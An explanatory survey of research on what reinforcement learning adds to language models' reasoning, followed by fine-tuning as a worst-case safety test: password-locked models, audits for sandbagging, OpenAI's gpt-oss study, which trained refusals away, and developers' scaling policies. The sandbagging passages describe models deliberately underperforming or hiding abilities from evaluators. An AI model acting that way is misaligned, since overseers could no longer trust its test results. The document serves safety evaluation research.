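Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared base models (Qwen2.5 at 7 billion to 32 billion parameters and Llama at 8 billion) with released versions that had gone through RL, drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem on six benchmarks. The RL models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9%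 at 128 attempts. Tests of programming and of mathematics with images gave similar results, though most of the models in those tests had already had some fine-tuning before RL.

The models also solved largely the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RL model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the RL model solved 20, and the starting model could also solve 19 of them.

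In a further experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 821 olympiad-level mathematics problems kept out of training.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 almost tripled, while pass@256 fell by about five points, with most of the drop coming after step 150. When the researchers raised the temperature of an RL model until its answers were about as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

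RL-trained models came out ahead in some comparisons. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RL algorithms, and all six resulting models scored slightly above the base model's pass@256 of 96.2% on MATH-500. Three were also marginally ahead on the 821 harder problems. These differences are small enough to be noise, but so are several of the differences in the base model's favour. The steady decline during longer training is stronger evidence for a loss of coverage.

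Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL methods keep a model within the limits of its base model. They contrast this with distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored clearly higher than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. They suspect that RL struggles to find new approaches because the model trains on its own attempts, and any attempt far from what it usually writes is likely to be nonsense and earn no reward.

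#### The reply from ProRL

ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged RL, reached a different conclusion. It found that longer training can expand the set of problems a model solves, according to Yang's summary in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026). Yue and colleagues had left open whether more RL might eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

Pass@256 fell as Yue and colleagues trained for longer, so longer training cannot be the whole explanation. The choice of training problems may also matter. Their run used 2,000 mathematics problems, while a later version of ProRL also trained on science and engineering.

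### Lucky guesses and limited samples

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k even when the questions aren't multiple-choice. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Models can often do better than random guessing by ruling out unlikely answers. If RL makes a model commit to one line of reasoning, the model may try fewer different answers, and its pass@k would then fall even though it had lost no mathematical ability.

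Yue and colleagues read the solutions to check whether correct answers came from guessing. On the GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME, where guessing is a greater concern, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the RL model for 4 of 6. They also removed 12 AIME problems whose answers the model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and the overall pattern stayed the same. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain the main result, although the hand checks on AIME cover very few problems.

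The opposite error comes from drawing too few samples. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. Even a success rate of 1.2% would produce 256 straight failures about one time in 20. The base model may therefore be able to solve a problem that it never solved in testing.

RL can find such rare successes because it may sample a problem far more often than the test does. If training returns to a problem 100 times and makes 16 attempts each time, a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. RL can then reinforce that success. On a test of 256 attempts, the problem would probably seem to have gone from impossible to solvable.

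The estimate of pass@k is also least precise at the largest k reported. Yue and colleagues drew exactly that many attempts per problem, so each problem counted as either solved or unsolved. With 30 AIME problems, one lucky success raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

### Problems at the edge of a model's competence

Researchers usually don't know what a released model's pre-training data contained, so they cannot tell whether a solution is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by training small models from scratch on artificial problems. Each problem is a short story about quantities, such as the number of animals in a zoo, and its difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations it requires. An answer counts as correct only if every step and the result are right, which excludes most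 lucky guesses.

They pre-trained models of 100 million parameters on problems with 2 to 10 operations. The resulting model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost never those with 15 to 20, even in 128 attempts. They then ran GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

RL sharpened performance on problems with 2 to 10 operations, raising pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. On harder problems, training on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 as well, including on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. The largest increase was 42%. The benefit disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard for the model.

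Zhang, Neubig and Yue use this result to reconcile the earlier studies. RL expands what a model can solve if pre-training has left room for improvement and the training problems are at the edge of the model's competence, where it fails most attempts but not all. Studies that test RL on material pre-training already covered will find only sharpening.

RL did not expand coverage on easy problems partly because it had almost no room to do so. The base model's pass@128 on problems with 2 to 10 operations was already near its maximum. Yue and colleagues' base model was also near its maximum on MATH-500, but it failed about 31% of their 821 harder problems in all 256 attempts, and RL still did not expand its coverage there. The two sets of results may be compatible if most of Yue and colleagues' training problems were too easy or too hard to be useful, but a study of tiny models on artificial arithmetic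 cannot establish that.

A second experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggests that RL needs little prior knowledge. They pre-trained models on problems of every difficulty in one kind of story, plus varying amounts of a second kind that contained only two-operation problems. When the second kind made up 0.1% of the data or less, RL did not extend the models' skill to it. At 1%, models trained with RL could solve even 20-operation problems in the second kind of story. The base model had seen the basic steps in that setting but no long solutions there, so RL seems to have combined skills that the model had learned separately.

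### Finishing, reliability and reach

Pass@k also hides the effect of the token limit, since an answer that the limit cuts off counts as wrong. Yang separated this effect from the others in 20 released RL models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. All 20 had started from models that already wrote long reasoning before answering. Yang drew eight answers per problem from each RL model and its starting model, on physics and mathematics, and split the gain in pass@1 into three parts:

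gain = finishing + reliability + reach.

Finishing is the part of the gain that comes from completing more answers within the limit, and reliability is the part that comes from getting a larger share of completed answers right. Reach is the RL model's score on problems where the starting model completed all eight answers and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems where the RL model did the same.

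Leaving reach aside, suppose the starting model completes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. The RL model completes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 54%. Of the 24-point gain, finishing more answers contributes (0.90 − 0.60) × 0.60, or 18 points, and being more reliable on finished answers contributes 0.60 × (0.60 − 0.50), or 6 points. The split depends slightly on the order of calculation, and the opposite order gives 15 and 9.

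At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, whether the model finished its answer accounted for 82% of the change in score. Much of this effect arose because the limits understated the starting model's ability. Yang selected problems on which the RL model had done better at 4,000 tokens, then gave the starting model 64,000. Its score rose from 44% to 80%, higher than the RL model's 68% at the shorter limit. On problems selected at 8,000 tokens, the starting model rose from 38% to 59%, close to the RL model's 65%.

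The pattern changes when each pair has the token limit that the RL model trained with. The table shows the average contributions on physics problems, in percentage points.

| Models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 whose starting model often ran out of tokens | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| 16 whose starting model usually finished | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| All 20 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Reach added an average of only 0.3 points across the 20 models, and at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets.

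The subtraction in the formula for reach made a large difference. At 16,000 tokens, the RL models solved 128 physics problems on which the starting model had completed eight wrong answers, but the starting models solved 153 on which the RL model had completed eight wrong answers. Most cases of both kinds probably come from the small number of samples, so the 128 problems alone are weak evidence of new abilities.

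Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved. In the largest group, of 121 problems, the starting model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts. Another 22 were no longer solved only by the RL model when Yang generated the answers again, and 9 differed only in the form of the answer. That left 3 problems, which together with 2 from the smaller group made up about 3.5% of the 144.

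Language models also compared correct and incorrect solutions to find the step that made the difference. In each of 26 cases where the starting model was right in one to four of its eight attempts, the decisive step appeared in at least one of its other solutions. In 17 of these cases, the model had written the step in a wrong solution but failed to follow it through. For these problems, RL seems to have made the models more consistent at using steps they could already produce.

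#### How far the result extends

These 20 pairs are not a good test of RL applied directly to a base model, because distillation had already widened what the starting models could do, so they may have had less left to gain. Yang's main physics set included only problems that another starting model could solve at least sometimes, which limits how much reach it can measure. But a harder set of 671 problems without this filter gave similar results, with reach between −0.6 and 1.8 points.

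The definition of reach is also strict, excluding any problem on which the starting model ran out of tokens even once, however hard the problem is. This affects the later version of ProRL, which trained with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Under Yang's main definition, its whole gain on physics came from finishing its answers. Its reach is 6.7 points if the definition also includes problems that the starting model never solved but where some attempts were cut off. Whether ProRL's model gained new abilities therefore depends partly on how unfinished answers are counted.

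Models trained for longer did not generally have more reach. Yang also calculated a version of reach that excludes problems solved only occasionally, and its correlation with the number of training steps was 0.13. The models also differed in data and algorithm, so longer training might still affect reach if everything else were held fixed.

### How few token choices RL changes

A gain in reliability could come from many small changes throughout a solution or from a few important ones. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* by comparing Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they trained with GRPO. On 120 AIME problems, RL raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

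In one experiment, the base model wrote each solution while the RL model ran alongside it. Wherever the two models differed on the most likely next token, the solution used the RL model's token. This happened at about 4% of positions. The experiment also included smaller changes to test which replacements mattered.

| How the model wrote the solution | Pass@1 | Share of RL's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.00% | 0% |
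| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's favourite token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| RL model's favourite token at disagreements | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| RL model alone | 19.32% | 100% |

Starting the base model's solutions with the word "Alright", which contains no mathematics, recovered about a third of the gain from RL. The RL model starts almost every solution this way, and the word probably leads the base model to reason more carefully. This part of the gain seems to be ability that the base model already had but the original test did not measure, since a different opening brought it out without any change to the weights.

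The later replacements contributed more, and simple rules, such as inserting words like "Wait" at fixed points, did not have the same benefit. Although the replacements were few, each one affected everything the base model wrote afterwards, and solutions became nearly twice as long. The result shows that the base model can write most of a good solution if another model guides it at certain points. The base model might rarely have made the other model's choices by itself.

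#### Making likely answers more likely

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tested whether RL simply exaggerates the base model's preferences. They used power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete response to a power (four in their tests) and rescales the results so they sum to one. This improved pass@1 on MATH-500 by 2.4 to 3.5 points for three base models, much less than RL did, and gave no consistent improvement on AIME.

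Power sampling and RL can change a model's responses in different ways. Suppose a model writes a correct response with a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one with a probability of 0.6. Power sampling lowers the chance of the correct response to 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴), or about 16%. RL would raise it, because the reward depends on whether the response is correct. "Sharpening" in the pass@k sense therefore does not mean that the model's most probable responses simply become more probable. The AIME result is less conclusive, because power sampling also made the model repeat itself and fail to finish more often.

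Mixing the two models kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model alone. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't have to come with the narrower coverage seen in RL models, although running both models for every token takes a lot of compute.

### Recalling facts the model already stores

Mathematics problems make it hard to separate what a model knows from how well it reasons. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used factual questions instead and told the models to answer without reasoning. They used RL to train three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, rewarding only correct answers. They also removed any test question that asked about a fact in the training set, so RL could not have taught the models the answers directly.

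Accuracy on Natural Questions, which consists of questions people typed into a search engine, rose from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama, from 22.8% to 36.9% for OLMo and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen. SFT on the same data helped much less, as did taking the most common of 32 answers from the original model.

The researchers then grouped the questions that the original models had answered wrongly by how often the correct answer appeared in 128 samples. RL corrected about 84% of the questions where it had appeared at least 65 times, and about 52% of those where it had appeared 9 to 16 times. A model's success rate with one attempt after RL often matched the original model's with 16 or 32 attempts. At 256 attempts, the difference between the two models had mostly disappeared. RL had mainly made the model more likely to give, on its first attempt, correct answers that it had previously given only rarely.

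RL also corrected 6% to 13% of the questions for which the right answer had never appeared in 128 samples. Such questions made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. This suggests that many of the facts were already present in the model but very hard to retrieve, though a few of the corrected answers may be good guesses. Some correct answers eventually turned up during RL, and the algorithm reinforced them. Judged by 128 samples, these questions would have seemed the least promising to train on.

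However, RL brought no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that the original models answered correctly only about 4% to 5% of the time. RL can help a model retrieve a fact stored during pre-training, but rewarding correct answers cannot teach a fact the model never learned unless the model happens to guess the answer.

### Gains from spurious rewards

If RL mostly brings out existing abilities, it might work even when the model learns very little from the rewards. Yang cites a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues in which spurious rewards, which do not properly track correctness, reproduced much of RL's gain. Yang also cites a study in which training on a single example recovered most of the gain from a full dataset.

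The random-reward runs of Clay and colleagues also showed that a large gain is poor evidence that a model has learned something new, particularly if only one family of models was tested. Suppose a model improves by 25 points with correct rewards and by 15 with random ones. The correct rewards are needed to explain only the other 10 points, and even those may come from better reliability on problems the model could already solve.

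### When pass@k works as a ceiling

A base model's pass@k is a reasonable upper estimate of its pass@1 after RL when the reward depends only on the final answer and the problems resemble material from pre-training. The test must also allow enough tokens for the base model to finish, use a large k, and exclude lucky guesses. The results of Yue and colleagues fit this description, and the base-model barrier theorem gives a reason to expect such limits in the worst case.

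Even then, the ceiling can be far above the score a model reaches. On the 821 olympiad-level problems, Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@256 of 69.1% before RL, but its pass@1 was only 28.3% after 450 steps. Models trained with each of the six RL algorithms in that study finished more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Pass@256 was correct as an upper limit, but it would have been a badly wrong forecast of the final score. Pass@64 did rank Kang and colleagues' SFT models well by their scores after RL, but it can do so even when it is far above those scores.

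Further training can take a model past the base model's pass@k when it gives the model new information. Worked solutions from a stronger model can do this, as distillation did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rewards for partial progress can also help with problems that the model almost never solves completely. When Bansal and colleagues applied RL directly to checkpoints from pre-training, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The gains from RL can also extend to harder problems when the training problems are at the edge of the model's competence.

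If a model fails a problem in all k attempts, its success rate on that problem is probably below about 3/k, or 1.2% for 256 attempts. Whether RL can build on a rate that low depends on how often training returns to the problem and whether progress on similar problems raises the rate in the meantime. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend periodically retesting the model during RL to find which problems have moved to the edge of its competence. A developer who does this can update the pass@k estimate before deciding that further training is pointless.

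## Fine-tuning as a safety test of what a model could reach

Safety evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer systems, and developers use the results to choose safeguards and decide whether to release a model. A low score is reassuring only if other people could not easily raise it. Some evaluators therefore fine-tune a model to be as good as possible at the dangerous task and then test it again. This can reveal abilities that ordinary prompts miss and gives some idea of what a skilled attacker could do with the same model.

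### What a test can establish

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can set lower bounds on a model's capability but not upper bounds. A model that finds a flaw in a program has shown that it can find that flaw, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a different prompt, different tools or more attempts.

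GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of memory error) in a security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and procedures, and it exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them over several attempts. Nobody had trained the model any further, so taking 5% as its limit would have badly underestimated its capability at the time, not just its future capability.

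A lower bound also depends on the test. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set. But real attacks are not drawn from that set, and Barnett and Thiergart note that a model might do much better in practice than on the test.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator, but could not include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the ability. Attainable capability is broader than either because it also includes what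 the model could do after further training.

Evaluators cannot try every reasonable prompt, so prompting alone cannot show that a model lacks a capability. Fine-tuning avoids some of the search for the right prompt, because the evaluator shows the model what a good answer looks like or rewards it for producing one.

### Recovering hidden abilities

Researchers need models whose abilities they already know to test how well fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues used password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password shows what the model can do. The researchers then fine-tuned the models without the password and measured how much of their performance returned.

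The result can be expressed as

share recovered = (score after fine-tuning − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

For example, if a model scores 10 when locked, 60 with the password and 55 after fine-tuning, fine-tuning has recovered 90% of the hidden performance.

Fine-tuning worked very well when the researchers had good demonstrations. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, so an evaluator may not need examples of every kind of problem.

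The quality of the demonstrations limited the results. Locked models trained on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, did better than that model but often remained far below their scores with the password, and adding more demonstrations did not solve this. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. A low score after such fine-tuning may partly reflect weak demonstrations.

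Evaluators who lack good demonstrations can use RL if they can check the answers, but this was less reliable. RL recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors in code. It recovered less in mathematics, where the locked models imitated a one-billion-parameter model that was very bad at math, so RL had few correct answers to reinforce. It recovered nothing from models that produced random tokens. Partial credit sped up training somewhat but made little difference overall, unlike in the single competition problem that Clay and colleagues studied.

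#### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

A year later, *The Elicitation Game* compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, which changes a network's internal activity while it answers but not its weights. It tested these methods on password-locked models and on a new kind of model that was harder to unlock. The table also includes the earlier result for fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions.

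| Method | Multiple-choice questions | Code generation, harder-to-unlock models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Recovered the ability in both kinds of model | Did not recover it |
| Activation steering | Did not recover it | Did not recover it |
| Fine-tuning | Recovered most of it with a few hundred examples (Greenblatt and colleagues) | Recovered it |

Prompting succeeded on one task and failed on another, and an evaluator testing a real model would not know which case applied. Combining methods seemed to improve the results. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the necessary access.

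These experiments may make fine-tuning look more reliable than it is. In tests with tiny models, Greenblatt and colleagues found that an ability hidden throughout training took two to four times as much data to recover as one hidden afterwards. Their locked models also attempted the tasks and sometimes succeeded, which gave RL successes to reinforce, but a model with a naturally hidden ability might never show it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also found that further training could recover planted abilities, but warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. That study had ten test models and one team of testers, too few to estimate how often its methods would succeed. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that success with an easily unlocked model may show only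 that the test was weak.

### Hidden abilities and abilities not yet learned

Recovering a planted ability is also different from predicting one that a model has not learned. In the experiments above, the researchers knew that the model could do the task, and they knew from its score with the password how much of the ability fine-tuning should be able to recover. Evaluators have no such score for an ability that would come from further training. Greenblatt and colleagues say that their models test only whether a method finds abilities that some prompt could bring out, not abilities that new tools or a long training run might add.

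The amount of training helps to show whether fine-tuning taught a model an ability or revealed one it already had. One demonstration is far too little to teach a model to program, so a large improvement after it is good evidence that the model already could. But a failure after a few hundred demonstrations is much weaker evidence of what a large training run could achieve. For instance, one GPT model solved no HumanEval problems until OpenAI fine-tuned it on public Python code. An evaluator who had tried only a handful of examples might have missed its potential.

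The purpose of the test determines whether newly learned skills should count. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, notes that a model trained directly on the tested task may learn the task from that training. This would mislead an evaluator who wanted to know whether the original model had been hiding the ability. But an evaluator who wants to know what other people could train the model to do needs to find abilities it learns during the test.

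### When fine-tuning can set an upper bound

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains how fine-tuning could put an upper bound on misuse. Evaluators form a team that stands in for the attackers and tries to get the most dangerous performance it can from the model. If the team is at least as skilled as the attackers and has at least as much labour, data and computing power, its best result should be at least as good as theirs. The post gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might use the model and be more skilled.

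The team's best result is only a lower bound on the capability the model can reach. Evaluators can treat it as an upper bound on what the attackers could reach only if they assume that the attackers would not find a better fine-tuning run. For example, if the team raises a model's score from 20 to 45, the evaluators know that the model can reach 45. They can also conclude that a less capable attacker probably will not exceed 45, but they cannot rule out that someone could reach 60.

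The bound also depends on the team's data. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations can miss abilities that exceed those of the demonstrators, and it can make a model worse if the model works best in a way unlike a human's. In one set of research engineering tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants did. RL doesn't need demonstrations, but evaluators must be able to recognize better answers and the model must sometimes produce them.

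Evaluators who worry about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, need the training tasks to resemble the test tasks closely. Suppose they have ten dangerous tasks, train on five and test on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one of the test tasks, the training may never have discouraged that behaviour. Choosing the five training tasks at random does not solve the problem with so few tasks.

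Training methods keep improving after a model is tested, and Redwood Research doubts that any team could match the whole machine learning research community. If the developer controls access to the model, the team can repeat its tests as outsiders publish better methods, and the developer can add safeguards or withdraw access. Neither response works once attackers have the weights. An upper bound on the capability of a model that anyone can download therefore has to account for later methods from the start.

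Barnett and Thiergart object that evaluators have no principled way to know whether they have obtained a model's best performance. A new training method, better tools or learning from material in the prompt might let the model succeed where it failed before. But they accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse if they were better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses, so they disagree with Redwood Research less than it first appears. They doubt that evaluators now meet this condition, especially against states, whose abilities are hard to judge from public information. They also think the problem is much harder when an AI system acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human had found.

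### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

In August 2025, OpenAI used this approach before releasing gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says a proper assessment of such a release should include reasonable ways malicious users could modify the models, including fine-tuning.

OpenAI first tested the larger model without this extra training and reports that it did not reach the indicative thresholds for High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. In biology, High capability means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. This test did not show whether an attacker could train the model to reach these thresholds.

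#### The assumed attacker

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, could collect relevant data, and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To represent this attacker, they continued training a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods.

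They trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then trained one version on biology tasks with access to a web browser and another on hacking exercises with a terminal. They kept some of the hardest exercises out of training for the final test. They did not try to improve the model's capacity for AI self-improvement, because they judged it far below the threshold and unlikely to rise much with a little more training.

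#### What the extra training changed

Fine-tuning raised scores substantially on many biology tests, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. On one test with long written answers, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned model exceeded the approximate expert score of 20%. Much of that gain probably came from knowledge the model already had, none of which was reflected in its first score. On a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, the model still scored below the experts despite training aimed at that weakness.

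OpenAI's o3, an earlier model that the company had judged to be below High capability, scored higher than fine-tuned gpt-oss on all but one of the internal biology tests and trailed by one point on the other. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit working on biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average.

Cybersecurity scores hardly changed. On the hardest hacking exercises, the improvement was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. No model completed any of the attacks on simulated computer networks without hints. The original model had not refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Most of its failures came from general problems such as wasting time or misusing tools, which its earlier training was already meant to correct. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and other ways of choosing among possible actions,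 but none added more than four percentage points.

The model solved more exercises when given more attempts. Extrapolating a curve fitted to pass@k gives an estimate of 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the hardest exercises, though the exact number is uncertain, as with other extrapolations. An attacker working privately on copied software might be able to make that many attempts, but repeated failures would make an attack on a live system much easier to notice.

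#### How strong the conclusion is

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either area. The results contributed to the decision to release the models.

The conclusion for biology relies heavily on the comparison with o3, which was close to the threshold for High capability. METR (2025), a research organization that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods, notes that o3 had exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. If Wallace and colleagues even moderately underestimated what fine-tuning could do, gpt-oss might have been nearer to the threshold than it seemed.

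They give several reasons why they may have done so. Their training data was limited and left out some relevant skills, their tools were simple, and more pre-training might have added knowledge that RL could not. They also have some evidence against the last reason. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology text in gpt-oss's pre-training data, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose data had not been reduced in this way, so putting the text back might not bring easy gains.

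Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other downloadable models and found that, on most biology tests, at least one of them already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the extra fine-tuning. They did not give those models the same worst-case training, so comparing them with the fine-tuned gpt-oss probably overstates how much the release added. But they warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of releases that each add only a little risk could eventually reach a dangerous level.

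METR made 17 recommendations during the study. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR's table lists eight as implemented, including five of the six most urgent. The changes included better checks on the test of laboratory procedures, because an earlier version had overestimated performance. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review, though it says this did not alter its conclusions.

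The review did not cover attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology company that extensively retrains the model for its own work, then releases the new weights. An attacker who started from those weights could benefit from far more training than they could afford alone. Researchers could check the bound directly by comparing the study's scores with the best that anyone later obtains from the same model on the same tests.

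### Safety margins and re-testing

A thorough test can still become outdated because developers keep training their models and outsiders find better ways to use them. Developers can allow for this by keeping a margin between a model's score and the danger threshold, and by retesting before later gains are likely to use up that margin.

#### Anthropic's former triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment if, since the last one, effective compute had risen at least fourfold or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order one earlier.

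Effective compute combines the amount of computing used for training with improvements in algorithms. A fourfold rise means a model has improved on the relevant tasks as much as if the developer had trained the older model with four times the compute. Such a rise could come from twice as much computing with algorithms that are twice as efficient. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training, but it used calendar time for fine-tuning and elicitation because it had no good way to measure their effect.

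These triggers do not correspond to a fixed number of points. Suppose a score rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. A fourfold increase then adds

10 × log₁₀ 4 ≈ 6 points.

If six months of better methods also add 6 points, a model could gain almost 12 points between assessments without setting off either trigger. A model that had been 10 points below the threshold would then cross it. Larger jumps can happen without any training, as when GPT-4 Turbo rose from 5% to 71%.

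The full assessment was supposed to anticipate some of these gains by considering what realistic attackers could achieve with fine-tuning, tools and expert prompts, and by allowing for the possibility that someone would steal or modify the model in the following months. Anthropic also promised to forecast how much the results would rise with further training and elicitation before the next assessment, but described these forecasts as informal and the effects as very difficult to estimate.

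The policy partly made up for this uncertainty by placing the burden of proof on Anthropic. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. For a model only just below the threshold, the company could also limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

#### Whether the margins were reliable

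An earlier version of the policy called for a sixfold scaling buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its public log of changes to the policy that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer (Anthropic, 2026). Its methods could not predict buffers with confidence, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk small because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic also found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or choosing the best of several answers.

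That review checked whether Anthropic had followed its policy, not whether later models had stayed within the predicted margin. To check the margin, a developer would need to record its forecast, retest the model after the stated amount of further training, and compare the actual gain with the forecast.

Experiments by Snell and colleagues suggest that a sixfold buffer is demanding. Their longest successful forecast of when an ability would appear covered only a 4.3-fold increase in training compute. They studied different models and abilities, though, so their results do not directly test Anthropic's buffer.

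Some safety margins rely on an easier ability appearing before a dangerous one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company conclude that a model was below its thresholds for automated AI research if the model could not yet complete a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks. Barnett and Thiergart object that the two abilities might appear together, or so close together that both appear between tests. More frequent testing helps only if there is a gap between them.

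The log also shows that it can be hard to judge a model close to a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it said that confidently ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

#### Anthropic's 2026 policy

Later that month, Anthropic replaced the policy with a substantially different one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version had committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following all of those recommendations alone.

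Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed publicly. If it decides that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

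The rules on timing no longer use a fourfold rise in effective compute. The change gives Anthropic more freedom to respond to gains from RL, tools or better prompting that a measure based on pre-training could miss. It also makes the rules harder for outsiders to check, because the company decides what counts as "significantly more capable". The policy provides for outside review of some reports, and requires it when a report both covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits information important for judging the risk.

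#### OpenAI's use of judgment

OpenAI also relies partly on judgment. Under the version of its Preparedness Framework that applied to the gpt-oss study, it bases decisions about thresholds on test results and other evidence, such as how sound the tests are. For gpt-oss, the company allowed for later gains by trying to produce them through worst-case fine-tuning before the release, instead of estimating a margin for them.

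METR asked for clear criteria for High capability and was not satisfied with the answer. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Without the thresholds, outsiders cannot tell how far the fine-tuned model fell short of High capability. METR suggests that developers give the public or outside reviewers concrete thresholds before running the tests that use them.
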